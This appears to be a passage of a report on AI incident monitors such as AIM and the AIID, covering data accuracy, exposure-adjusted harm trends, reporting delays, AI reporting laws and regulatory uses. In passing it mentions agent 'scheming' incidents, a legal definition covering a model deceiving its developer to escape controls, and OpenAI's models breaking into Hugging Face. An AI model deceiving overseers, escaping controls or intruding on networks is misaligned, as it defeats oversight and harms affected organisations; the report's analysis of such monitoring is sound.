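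Other studies found much higher correlations. Hoffmann and colleagues cite one of 0.80 between GDELT and a record that people compiled from *The New York Times*, and another of 0.84 between GDELT and ICEWS during a year of mass protest in Egypt. The second result may partly reflect mistakes that the two systems share, but it also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the databases agree more when the number of protests rises sharply. Both systems clearly showed the wave of protests in Venezuela in early 2014.

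Large increases may therefore be visible even in poor data. Large decreases are less certain to be visible because articles about the reason for a decrease can replace articles about the events, as happened with the Cruise suspension.

### Which lessons apply to AI monitors

The false-alarm rates for GDELT don't carry over to AIM. In 2016, GDELT matched single sentences against dictionaries. As Singer explains in *Using Big Data to monitor societal events shows promise*, such a system could mistake a politician "protesting" a rival's remarks for a demonstration. A language model that reads the whole article should rarely make that error. Problems caused by the choice of sources and the unit of counting are more likely to carry over, since reading articles more accurately doesn't fix them.

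Hoffmann and colleagues tried to clean GDELT's data by training software to find false alarms. They first used only the information in GDELT's own records, such as an event's tone and number of articles, but this didn't work. When they added the text of the articles, precision reached 74% and recall 83%. People who download a monitor's labels without the articles may also struggle to find false alarms, because a wrong record can look normal.

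Adding more sources doesn't necessarily help much. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, tested this at the German institute over two weeks in July 2023, when the institute reported 20 health threats. A selection of 56 sources in EIOS contained 15 of them among 1,138 articles. A selection of more than 1,000 sources contained 16, and they usually appeared about half a day earlier, but the institute would have had to screen 35,546 articles to find them. The institute's own reports were the only standard for comparison, so the test leaves out any threats that the institute missed.

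When the researchers in the same study checked the 56 sources in December 2023, only 35 were still supplying articles. EIOS listed five of the others as inactive, but the remaining 16 looked normal and contained nothing. This fault would be easy to miss in any monitor, because someone plotting the number of reports over time could mistake a broken feed for a quiet month.

Adding news sources can make a count rise even when events have not increased. Wang and colleagues note that GDELT kept adding outlets without fully explaining when or how, which makes a sudden rise in its data hard to interpret. ICEWS kept its sources more consistent over nearly 25 years. A monitor can improve its coverage and still track trends if it publishes one count from all its sources and another from a fixed group of outlets it has followed from the start.

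Wang and colleagues found that correlations improved when they used weekly or monthly totals instead of daily ones. Longer periods could also improve the correlation for self-driving cars. If the DMV recorded an average of 120 collisions a year with a standard deviation of 40, and the AIID again picked up 8% at random, the formula above would give an expected correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the monthly counts. But the DMV comparison covers only six full years, too few to measure a yearly correlation with any confidence.

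Regular checks of random records are useful in the meantime. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) employs about 200 experts to record political violence and protest by hand, with three rounds of review. *LEMONADE* (2025) describes a further check, in which ACLED's staff compared 1,265 random events with the project's rules. Five had the wrong event type and 32 left out a person or group involved. Fewer than 1% of the individual labels were wrong. This check can't find events that the experts missed, but it shows how far users can trust the recorded ones. The OECD has published nothing similar for AIM's current software.

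## Estimating whether a harm is growing

Even an accurate count of incidents can't show by itself whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. These three factors multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Suppose people hold 1 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, one in 1,000 causes harm, and a monitor records 10% of the cases. The monitor will have 100 incidents. Here are four ways for that number to double in the second year:

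| | Conversations | Harms per 1,000 | Share reported | Actual harms | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| More danger | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| More reporting | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Safer, but more use and reporting | 4 million | 0.25 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |

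In the last row, each conversation is a quarter as likely to cause harm and the total harm hasn't changed, but the count has still doubled. Duplicate entries would be a fourth factor.

The question "is this harm growing?" can refer to the total harm or the harm per exposure. Someone planning services for victims needs to know the total, while someone judging whether a product has become safer needs the harm per exposure.

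News stories usually give the number of incidents without the amount of AI use. Booth (2026), a TIME reporter, wrote that reports of incidents in the AIID rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. AI use was also growing quickly, and ChatGPT alone went from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to 300 million a year later, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. But dividing AIID incidents by ChatGPT users would be meaningless, because the AIID also covers cars, police cameras and much else unrelated to ChatGPT. The 4.9-fold rise in "scheming" incidents on X can't be adjusted for use either, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed.

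### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD compares AIM's entries with all news about AI. On AIM's front page, it notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". This means that coverage of AI in general has grown faster than coverage of incidents.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the entries in AIM into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some shares are growing, some rise and fall, and some are declining. A theme's share can fall even if the harm doesn't, because the shares have to add up to 100%. If the total number of entries triples while one theme falls from 10% of them to 5%, that theme still has 1.5 times as many entries as before.

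Dividing the number of incident stories by the total number of AI stories removes the distortion caused by adding outlets to the news feed, since both counts should rise and the ratio should stay about the same.

The amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI, because product launches, share prices and new laws all produce AI stories without anyone using AI more. Suppose the feed grows from 1,000 AI events a day to 3,000, mainly because of stories about investment, while incidents rise from 30 to 60. Incidents fall from 3% of AI news to 2%. But if people used AI only 50% more, and the press reported the same share of harms as before, the number of harms per use rose by a third. Conversely, when reporters write less about AI companies' finances, incidents can become a larger share of AI news even if harms are no more frequent.

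This ratio measures how much of the public conversation about AI is about harm, so the OECD's subtitle for AIM, "Automated media discourse monitor", describes it fairly.

### The SORT method

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately. They start by writing a precise question with four parts, which they call SORT:

- Subject: who or what is at risk.
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm.
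- Risk event: the harm to be counted.
- Timeframe: the period, such as a calendar year.

The question has the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" This form is adapted from PICO, a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions. Writing the question down forces analysts to state which denominator they chose. The choice matters because harm per user can rise while harm per conversation falls, for example if each user starts having many more conversations.

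The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the number, such as compulsory crash reports |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | No single source is complete, but several together give an estimate |
| 3 | Asking experts for a range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
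| 4 | Abstaining | The experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree |

Incident databases are usually used at the second tier, where they provide a lower bound on the harm. The final answer can't be more certain than the weaker of the two estimates.

Dividing harm by exposure in each period shows whether each use has become more or less dangerous. Together with the change in exposure, this gives four possible trajectories:

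| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't establish one of the two directions, the harm is "unclassifiable".

The label "mitigating" is more reassuring than it should be, because total harm can still be rising, as Mengesha and colleagues stress. Harm per exposure can also fall without any safeguards, although they take the label as a sign that safeguards are working. Suppose 1,000 people use a system for a risky task and 10% come to harm. If another 2,000 people start using it for an easier task with a 1% risk, the average falls from 10% to 4%, although the risk to the first group has not changed.

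### Self-driving crashes per mile

Self-driving cars are the best case for the method because US companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. The rule covers crashes above certain thresholds if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury.

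The mileage is less certain. An industry association publishes running totals, but not for calendar years. By interpolating between them, the researchers estimated that self-driving cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024. For 2025 they used two milestones that Waymo had announced, 100 million total miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. They scaled these up to the whole industry and got about 187 million miles for the year:

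2024: 537 ÷ 57 = 9.4 crashes per million miles

2025: 1,021 ÷ 187 = 5.5 crashes per million miles

Crashes nearly doubled, but miles more than tripled, so the rate fell by about 42%.

The weakest step is the scaling, because it depends on an estimate of Waymo's share of the industry. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures, Waymo's 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports. A share of crashes is a good substitute for a share of miles only if Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors. The crash rate falls from 9.4 per million miles with either figure. With 49%, the industry drove about 245 million miles in 2025 and had 4.2 crashes per million. With 68%, it drove about 145 million and had 7.0. The rate would have stayed at 9.4 only if the whole industry had driven about 108 million miles, and Waymo alone probably drove more than that.

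The fall in the rate is therefore convincing, but the rate includes crashes of all kinds. A drop in minor crashes could hide a rise in serious ones, so a separate rate for injuries would be useful. The same crash can also appear more than once if several companies report it.

The trend is much less clear from news reports. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 self-driving incidents in the AIID by the 23.4 million miles that companies reported driving autonomously in California between December 2020 and November 2024, and got a rate of 1.7 incidents per million miles. The rate declined over the period, but chance could easily explain the decline. Some of the incidents also happened outside California, while the mileage covered only California.

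### Chatbots and self-harm

No regulator collects figures on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, so Mengesha and colleagues had to combine partial sources. They wanted to estimate how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm between US users and chatbots included a reply that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They treated each such conversation as a harm, whether or not anyone was injured.

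Their estimate has three steps:

1. They estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, the US share of its users and its share of web traffic to chatbots. The estimate rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations, according to OpenAI, show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
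3. They multiplied by the share of replies that failed. Based on OpenAI's published tests, they put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Failed conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share that failed | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

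The trajectory is "mitigating", even though failed conversations increased by 1.6 million. Matching entries in AIM rose almost tenfold, but mostly because of duplicates and general articles.

These estimates apply one company's figures to every chatbot, but the others may have done worse. If other chatbots handled 35% of the conversations in 2025 and still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure rate would be about 43% instead of 33%, and the total would be 5.1 million instead of 4 million. Harm per conversation would still have fallen, but by much less. The result might also differ for teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases and often use companion apps such as Character.AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers separately.

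OpenAI's failure rates are a bigger weakness. The company tested its models on "challenging" conversations, which are probably harder than typical ones. This wouldn't matter much if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same factor, because the factor would cancel out. But OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% failure rate for early 2024 is an assumption. If chatbots actually failed in less than a third of conversations in 2024, harm per conversation rose.

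The number of users hardly affects the trend in harm per conversation. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure gives the failure rate again. Even a large error in the 0.15% would not change the trend if it was the same in both years.

The researchers estimate uncertainty as if harm and exposure were independent, although they calculated one from the other. They give each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true number is 95% likely to lie between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of random values for harm and exposure and classifies each draw. In the published result, 58.6% of draws are "mitigating", 9.8% "escalating" and 31.6% "unclassifiable".

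The percentages are also easy to misread. Under the researchers' assumptions, there is about an 82% chance that harm per conversation fell by more than 5%. The published figure is only 58.6% because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when some draws point in the opposite direction. For self-driving cars, where the draws mostly agree, the published figure is 91%.

Comparing whole years also hides what happened within 2025. If the number of users grew steadily that year, the same figures imply about 150,000 failed conversations a week in July and about 29,000 in December. The December figure is slightly lower than the one for January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many US users. The annual total rose even though, on these estimates, the problem was shrinking quickly by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within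 one period.

### When the right answer is "unknown"

Mengesha and colleagues decided not to give a trajectory for investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion, but these figures cover all investment fraud. The FBI first devoted a section of its annual report to AI in the 2025 edition, which counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, so there was no earlier figure to compare. The AIID's matching entries for 2025 were too imprecise to help much, since they implied anywhere between 23 and 970,166 victims.

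Exposure was an even bigger problem, because nobody counts scam attempts. An analyst could instead divide complaints by the number of American adults online, which has been stable at about 249 million. Complaints per person would then be up by about half, and the harm would appear to be escalating. But if scammers tripled their attempts, complaints per attempt halved, and the trajectory would be "mitigating". The researchers suspect that attempts grew faster than losses but consider the evidence too weak to say so formally.

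They also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial companies. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at financial firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches at financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. The apparent fall at large firms could easily be noise, because about 70% of the breaches were at firms of unknown size and the organisations that contribute data to Verizon change every year.

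Declining to judge whether a harm is growing is somewhat useful because it shows which data are missing. For scams, a regular survey of how many AI-generated investment offers people had received would help more than collecting more news articles.

### Correcting for reporting delay

The most recent months in an incident database usually look quieter than they were, because some reports haven't arrived yet. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting:

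estimated incidents = recorded incidents ÷ share normally reported by now

If a monitor normally records 80% of incidents within a month and has recorded eight from last month, the estimated total for that month is ten.

Abraham and colleagues used this method on 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID, dated between March 2017 and September 2025. For incidents since 2021, the median reporting delay was one day, and 97.7% were reported within four months. They therefore adjusted only the counts for the last four months, multiplying the latest month's count by up to five.

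A factor of five seems too high. If half of all incidents are reported within a day, roughly half of a month's incidents should be reported by the end of that month, so doubling the count should be enough.

In other ways the correction may be too small. The one-day median appears to measure how quickly the first article came out, but an AIID editor may not add the incident until much later. The Croatian deepfakes that Atherton found in 2026 had been in the press since 2023 and 2024. Recent incidents also make delays look shorter than they are. If an incident from August 2025 first becomes public in 2027, its long delay can't appear in data collected in October 2025.

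Each type of harm needs its own correction. In the same paper, the mean delay was 170 days for self-driving incidents, compared with 17 days for deepfakes since 2021.

### Correcting for exposure and media attention

Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure by counting the stars that users had given to eight popular deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star works like a bookmark. They halved each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. They estimated media attention from Google Trends data on worldwide searches for "deepfake".

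They then built a statistical model of how many incidents to expect each month, based on the stars, the searches and a curve for the passage of time. Software looked for lasting changes in the gap between the actual and expected numbers. The gap moved from below average to above average in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months, whereas the raw number of incidents didn't surge until 2023. The researchers concluded that deepfakes had become "endemic", meaning persistently common, a year before this was visible in the counts.

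The date of the break is uncertain. When the researchers weighted old stars differently, the break moved to February 2022. With a more sensitive setting, the gap didn't move above average until January 2023. Another check gave September 2021, although it used the same 24-month weighting and sensitivity as the main analysis. The possible dates span 16 months. The researchers link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but the date is too uncertain to tie the break to a particular release.

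The bigger problem is that the gap leaves out steady growth. The model includes a curve over time, so it treats any smooth increase in incidents as expected and subtracts it. Deepfakes could become steadily more harmful for years without changing the gap. A break shows that incidents departed from the fitted curve, but it doesn't show that each deepfake tool or user became more dangerous.

GitHub stars are also a doubtful measure of use. A criminal who clones a voice on a commercial website adds no stars, a student who bookmarks a project may never run it, and one person can make thousands of fakes. This matters for the 2025 results. Between February and September, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the study, but the adjusted signal was close to its long-term average because stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had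 returned to normal or stars had outpaced incidents.

The Google Trends adjustment has a different weakness, which is that it could remove some of the harm the researchers wanted to measure. It is meant to remove incidents that appear only because reporters and contributors are paying more attention, but serious incidents also lead people to search. For example, the fake explicit images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 were a real harm and also gave people a reason to look up the word "deepfake".

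The estimated effect of attention is also imprecise. A typical increase in searches (one standard deviation) was associated with 88% more incidents, but the data are compatible with anything from a 15% decrease to a fourfold increase. This range is too wide to rule out an effect of attention or to establish its size.

It would be better to directly measure the share of cases that appear in the news. Each year, a researcher could take a random sample of deepfake fraud cases from police or court records and check how many had been in the news. If the share rose from 5% to 10%, half of the later news count would be due to better coverage. This would work only for harms that reach the police or the courts, but it wouldn't depend on what people type into a search engine.

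Monitoring can also increase the attention a harm receives. Abraham and colleagues report that a blog post from the AI Incident Database (AIID) called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, under a headline that described the blog post as a study. Coverage like this can lead reporters to look for more cases, which then enter the database. In a later roundup, the AIID (2026) attributes the number of deepfake scams among its new entries to their prominence in reporting.

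### When the monitor changes its method

Trends are easiest to trust when the method of counting stays the same. AIM's changed in November 2024, when the OECD replaced its older machine-learning software with language models. A new classifier can change the count even if the number of incidents doesn't change, because the number of flagged events depends on both precision and recall:

flagged events = real incidents × recall ÷ precision

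Suppose there are 100 real incidents a month. A classifier with 60% recall and 90% precision flags about 67 events. Replacing it with one that has 90% recall and 75% precision raises that to 120, an increase of about 80% with no change in the number of real incidents. A program that searches for turning points, like the one in the deepfake study, would probably detect the jump but couldn't identify its cause.

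AIM's definition of an incident changed along with its software. In its note on the old method, the OECD describes an incident as an "unexpected or unintended event" that could involve actual harm, potential harm or a system performing differently than expected. The current definition requires actual harm but doesn't require the event to be unintended. A deepfake scam that goes as the scammer planned fits the new definition, but arguably not the old one.

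The labels changed too. The old severity scale had a separate level for deaths, while recent entries show only "AI incident" or "AI hazard" in that field. In the OECD's test, the old software chose the right type of harm only 57% of the time, so an apparent rise in psychological harm after November 2024 could be due to better labelling.

The usual fix is to apply the new method to the old data. The OECD's methodology page describes this work as under way for "historical incidents and hazards" collected before the change. If this covers only the entries already in AIM, the new models can remove old false alarms but can't recover incidents that the old software rejected. Counts for the earlier years would then be too low, and growth since 2024 would look faster than it was. To avoid this, the OECD would also have to reprocess the news events it discarded at the time.

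Relabelling also makes AIM's running total hard to interpret. The OECD showed about 17,991 entries when the newest was dated 29 September 2026, and about 18,935 when the newest was dated 10 November. The total grew by an average of 22 entries a day between those dates, and by 29 a day over the next four days. The faster growth could reflect more incidents, a busy week of news, or changes to old entries.

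Another solution is to run both methods side by side for several months. If the old software flags 67 events in a month and the new models flag 120, an analyst can multiply the older counts by 1.8 to make them comparable. But each type of harm would need its own multiplier, because the old software might have caught nearly every robotaxi crash while missing most deepfake scams.

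## Using incident monitors in regulation and oversight

Regulators can order companies to report harms directly, while researchers who count news stories have to guess what share of harms the press covers. But the AI laws that require such reports cover only a small part of what monitors record, and the reports mostly stay private, so officials still have reasons to use news-based monitors. How accurate a monitor must be depends on what they use it for.

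### What companies must report

Three laws contain reporting duties specific to AI, and the EU's has two:

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Formally applies, but to few systems if any |
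| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | Applies |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | The same as in California | 72 hours, in the version signed in December 2025 | Starts in January 2027 |

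Mengesha and colleagues found no duty in any of these laws to publish the reports.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those rules and the requirements for high-risk systems, but not Article 73. The postponed rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

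The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, a company that sells a hiring tool today and never redesigns it might never have to report an incident. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

The offices that would receive the reports weren't ready either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in summer 2026, only five countries had fully notified the European Commission of their contact points, and three more had done so provisionally. The Commission had published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 but had not issued a final version.

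The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The code of practice for these models, not Article 73, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm group act legal. Companies must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

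Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how to analyse the data. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model, and loss of control over one, and they count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can count before anyone is harmed. New York adopted the same definition, replacing an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or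 $1 billion in damage.

### What the reporting duties miss

Most incidents in the AIID and AIM fall outside these laws. A voice-cloning program used for fraud isn't normally a high-risk system, and its maker usually isn't a frontier developer. A frontier model that broke into another company's network without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not count as an incident under California's law. Banks already report computer failures under a separate EU law, so they would have to file an extra report under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

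Lawyers also disagree about what the AI Act's reporting duties cover. OpenAI filed a serious incident report in 2026, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Act may not have required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was reportable but that future incidents of this kind may not be. If specialists can't agree on such a prominent case, companies will probably interpret the duties differently, and the number of reports will partly depend on how cautious their lawyers are.

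Companies can report only the incidents they know about. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitoring found the rest. When an AI system harms someone who isn't a customer, the company may first learn of it from a news story.

### Prompting an inquiry

A simple rule shows how sure an official has to be before acting on a monitor's entry. Let p be the probability that the entry is right, L the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

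p > C ÷ (C + L)

Opening an inquiry is cheap. If reading the articles and phoning the company costs $100 of an official's time, and catching a real problem early saves $10,000, an inquiry is worthwhile when the chance that an entry is correct exceeds 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%. Inquiries would therefore be worthwhile even if 98 of every 100 entries were wrong. A false alarm does little damage because the official checks the sources before taking further action. A missed incident costs more, so a monitor for this purpose should flag doubtful cases. Staff time limits how many entries officials can check. At an hour each, AIM's 30 or so new entries a day would keep about four people busy.

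Incident monitors could help enforce a new EU ban. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The makers of these systems are unlikely to report themselves, but a local news story about fake nude images at a school, as in Almendralejo, may name the app, which an authority could then investigate.

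*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Officials would hear about incidents at such well-known companies without a monitor, so a monitor is more useful when the company is obscure or the only coverage is in another language.

According to A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance stresses that the EU wants to align its incident monitoring with AIM and the OECD's reporting framework. Shared definitions would make it easier to compare official reports with news-based entries. However, this is a plan for common standards and does not show an authority acting on AIM's data.

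### Checking whether companies report

An authority that receives confidential reports could compare them with a monitor's list and ask companies about any incident they did not report. This requires much higher precision than an inquiry does, and the monitor's list must have the correct company, date and severity for each incident.

Suppose a monitor lists 200 incidents as reportable, but only 120 are. If companies reported 108 of the 120, they met their duty 90% of the time. A regulator who trusted the list would find reports for only 108 of 200 incidents, or 54%, and might conclude that companies were hiding almost half.

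Even a perfect list of publicly reported incidents would overstate compliance, because companies have the strongest reason to report incidents that are already in the news. A company that reported every public incident but no private ones would appear fully compliant.

With both lists, a regulator could also estimate how many incidents are on neither, a method that epidemiologists call capture-recapture. If companies report 60 incidents, the monitor finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

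60 × 80 ÷ 40 = 120

The two lists contain 100 different incidents between them, and an estimated 20 more are missing from both. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents are more likely to be on both, so the true total is probably higher.

*Whose Risks Count?* carried out a related check using public documents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The study collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in them. Language models sorted both into the 24 subdomains of MIT's taxonomy. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed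 that type of risk:

| Company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the kind of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

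The difference between types of harm is the most convincing result. Prior disclosures matched 1% of the harms to society in the real data, but 29% when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. Chance therefore can't explain why so few of these harms matched a prior disclosure.

The overall figure of 50% is less informative. The study's standard for disclosure is lenient, since a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as disclosure for any later incident of that type. Even if the researchers had accepted a mention of any AI harm, 26% of incidents would still have had no match. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mostly because companies started listing more AI risks, which doesn't show that they became better at reporting incidents.

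An omission isn't necessarily a violation, because the filings exist to protect investors and a company may legally leave out a risk that wouldn't matter to them. The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. A regulator with access to confidential incident reports could run a more direct test by looking in them for the incident itself instead of a warning about that type of risk.

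### Setting priorities

Officials who must decide which harms to prioritize need a monitor whose error rates are similar across categories. If 30% of the entries in every category are wrong, ranking harms by number of entries still gives the right order. Suppose instead that a monitor has 100 entries on robotaxi crashes, 10% of them wrong, and 150 on job losses, 60% of them wrong because they are forecasts. Removing the wrong entries leaves 90 and 60, which reverses the ranking. Differences in how often the press covers each harm can distort the ranking further. Officials also need an estimate of exposure to tell whether a harm is escalating or just becoming more visible.

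It's safer to use a monitor to put a harm on the agenda than to rank it against others, because a wrong ranking can waste a year's budget before anyone notices. Government officials whom Mengesha and colleagues interviewed thought that knowing even a minimum number of incidents would help with risk assessments.

Those interviews were part of a wider consultation on what people would need from incident data. Between January and April 2026, the researchers consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals from nine sectors, 31 by video and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultation. Participants said they relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In finance, compliance teams depended on news links that people shared informally.

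Of the 44 people surveyed, 42 said they would use published results on a dashboard if they could trust them. They would need four things:

- a transparent method that others can reproduce;
- clear rules for what is included;
- an open account of reporting bias and missing data;
- consistency over time.

AIM meets these conditions only partly. The OECD publishes its definitions and warns about the limits of media coverage. But its methodology page doesn't include the models' full instructions, so outsiders can't reproduce the labels. AIM's counts from before and after November 2024 also aren't comparable.

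The survey is weak evidence of demand. The researchers asked about their own proposal, the participants already worked on AI risk, and only four came from government. The paper's text also contradicts its table on one result. Mengesha and colleagues write that knowing which risks are growing was among the tasks respondents found hardest. But in the table, 23 of the 44 respondents rated it easy (4 or 5 on a scale from 1, "very hard", to 5, "very easy") and only 13 rated it hard (1 or 2). The researchers may have printed the scale backwards.

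### Emergency response

False alarms do the most harm when officials act before they can check. Suppose that ordering a company to shut down a widely used AI service costs $20 million if the alarm is false and prevents $30 million of harm if it is real. The order is then worthwhile only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%, compared with 1% for an inquiry. A hospital that switches off a working diagnostic tool may also harm patients, and staff who respond to several false alarms may ignore the next real one.

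No news-based monitor is likely to reach 40% precision for emergencies, because emergencies are rare. AIM adds about 11,000 entries a year. If two of them were real emergencies, and software recognised both but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, officials would receive about 112 alarms, of which fewer than 2% would be real.

Such an alarm would still justify a phone call. The practical approach is to act in stages, taking disruptive steps only after a simple check has raised the probability that the emergency is real. An official could ask the company for its logs within the hour and consider a shutdown only if the logs confirm the problem.

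Incident monitors can also be too slow for emergencies, when direct contact with the company is more useful. California requires a report within 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk. A news-based monitor can't flag an incident until a reporter has written about it, and the AIID probably took about two months to add the San Antonio flood. Software that searches social media for chat transcripts can be faster, but its evidence is often a single person's screenshot.

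### How a blog post became a study

Even a careful monitor can't control how other people describe its findings. The Guardian reported on Atherton's AIID blog post about deepfake fraud under the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds" (quoted by Abraham and colleagues).

The post was an editor's informal interpretation of recent entries. Measuring the scale of fraud would have required an estimate of how many cases the database had missed. Between February and September 2025, the AIID recorded about 13 deepfake incidents of all kinds a month worldwide, far too few to show that fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The headline may still be true, since the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioning AI in one year. But a legislator who read only the headline would reasonably assume that somebody had measured the fraud.

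McGregor, a co-author of the paper, belongs to the nonprofit that runs the AIID, so this criticism comes partly from inside the organization. Abraham and colleagues see the episode as a sign that the public wants such verdicts, and that whoever issues them is responsible for getting them right. They propose that expert panels declare which phase a harm has reached, as health agencies do with epidemics. A panel would at least have to give its reasons, but a newspaper could shorten its verdict just as easily.

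### Errors that name companies and people

Incorrect totals mislead readers, and entries that blame the wrong company or person can also damage reputations. If 98% of AIM's roughly 19,500 entries were correct about who was responsible, about 390 would still accuse the wrong company or person.

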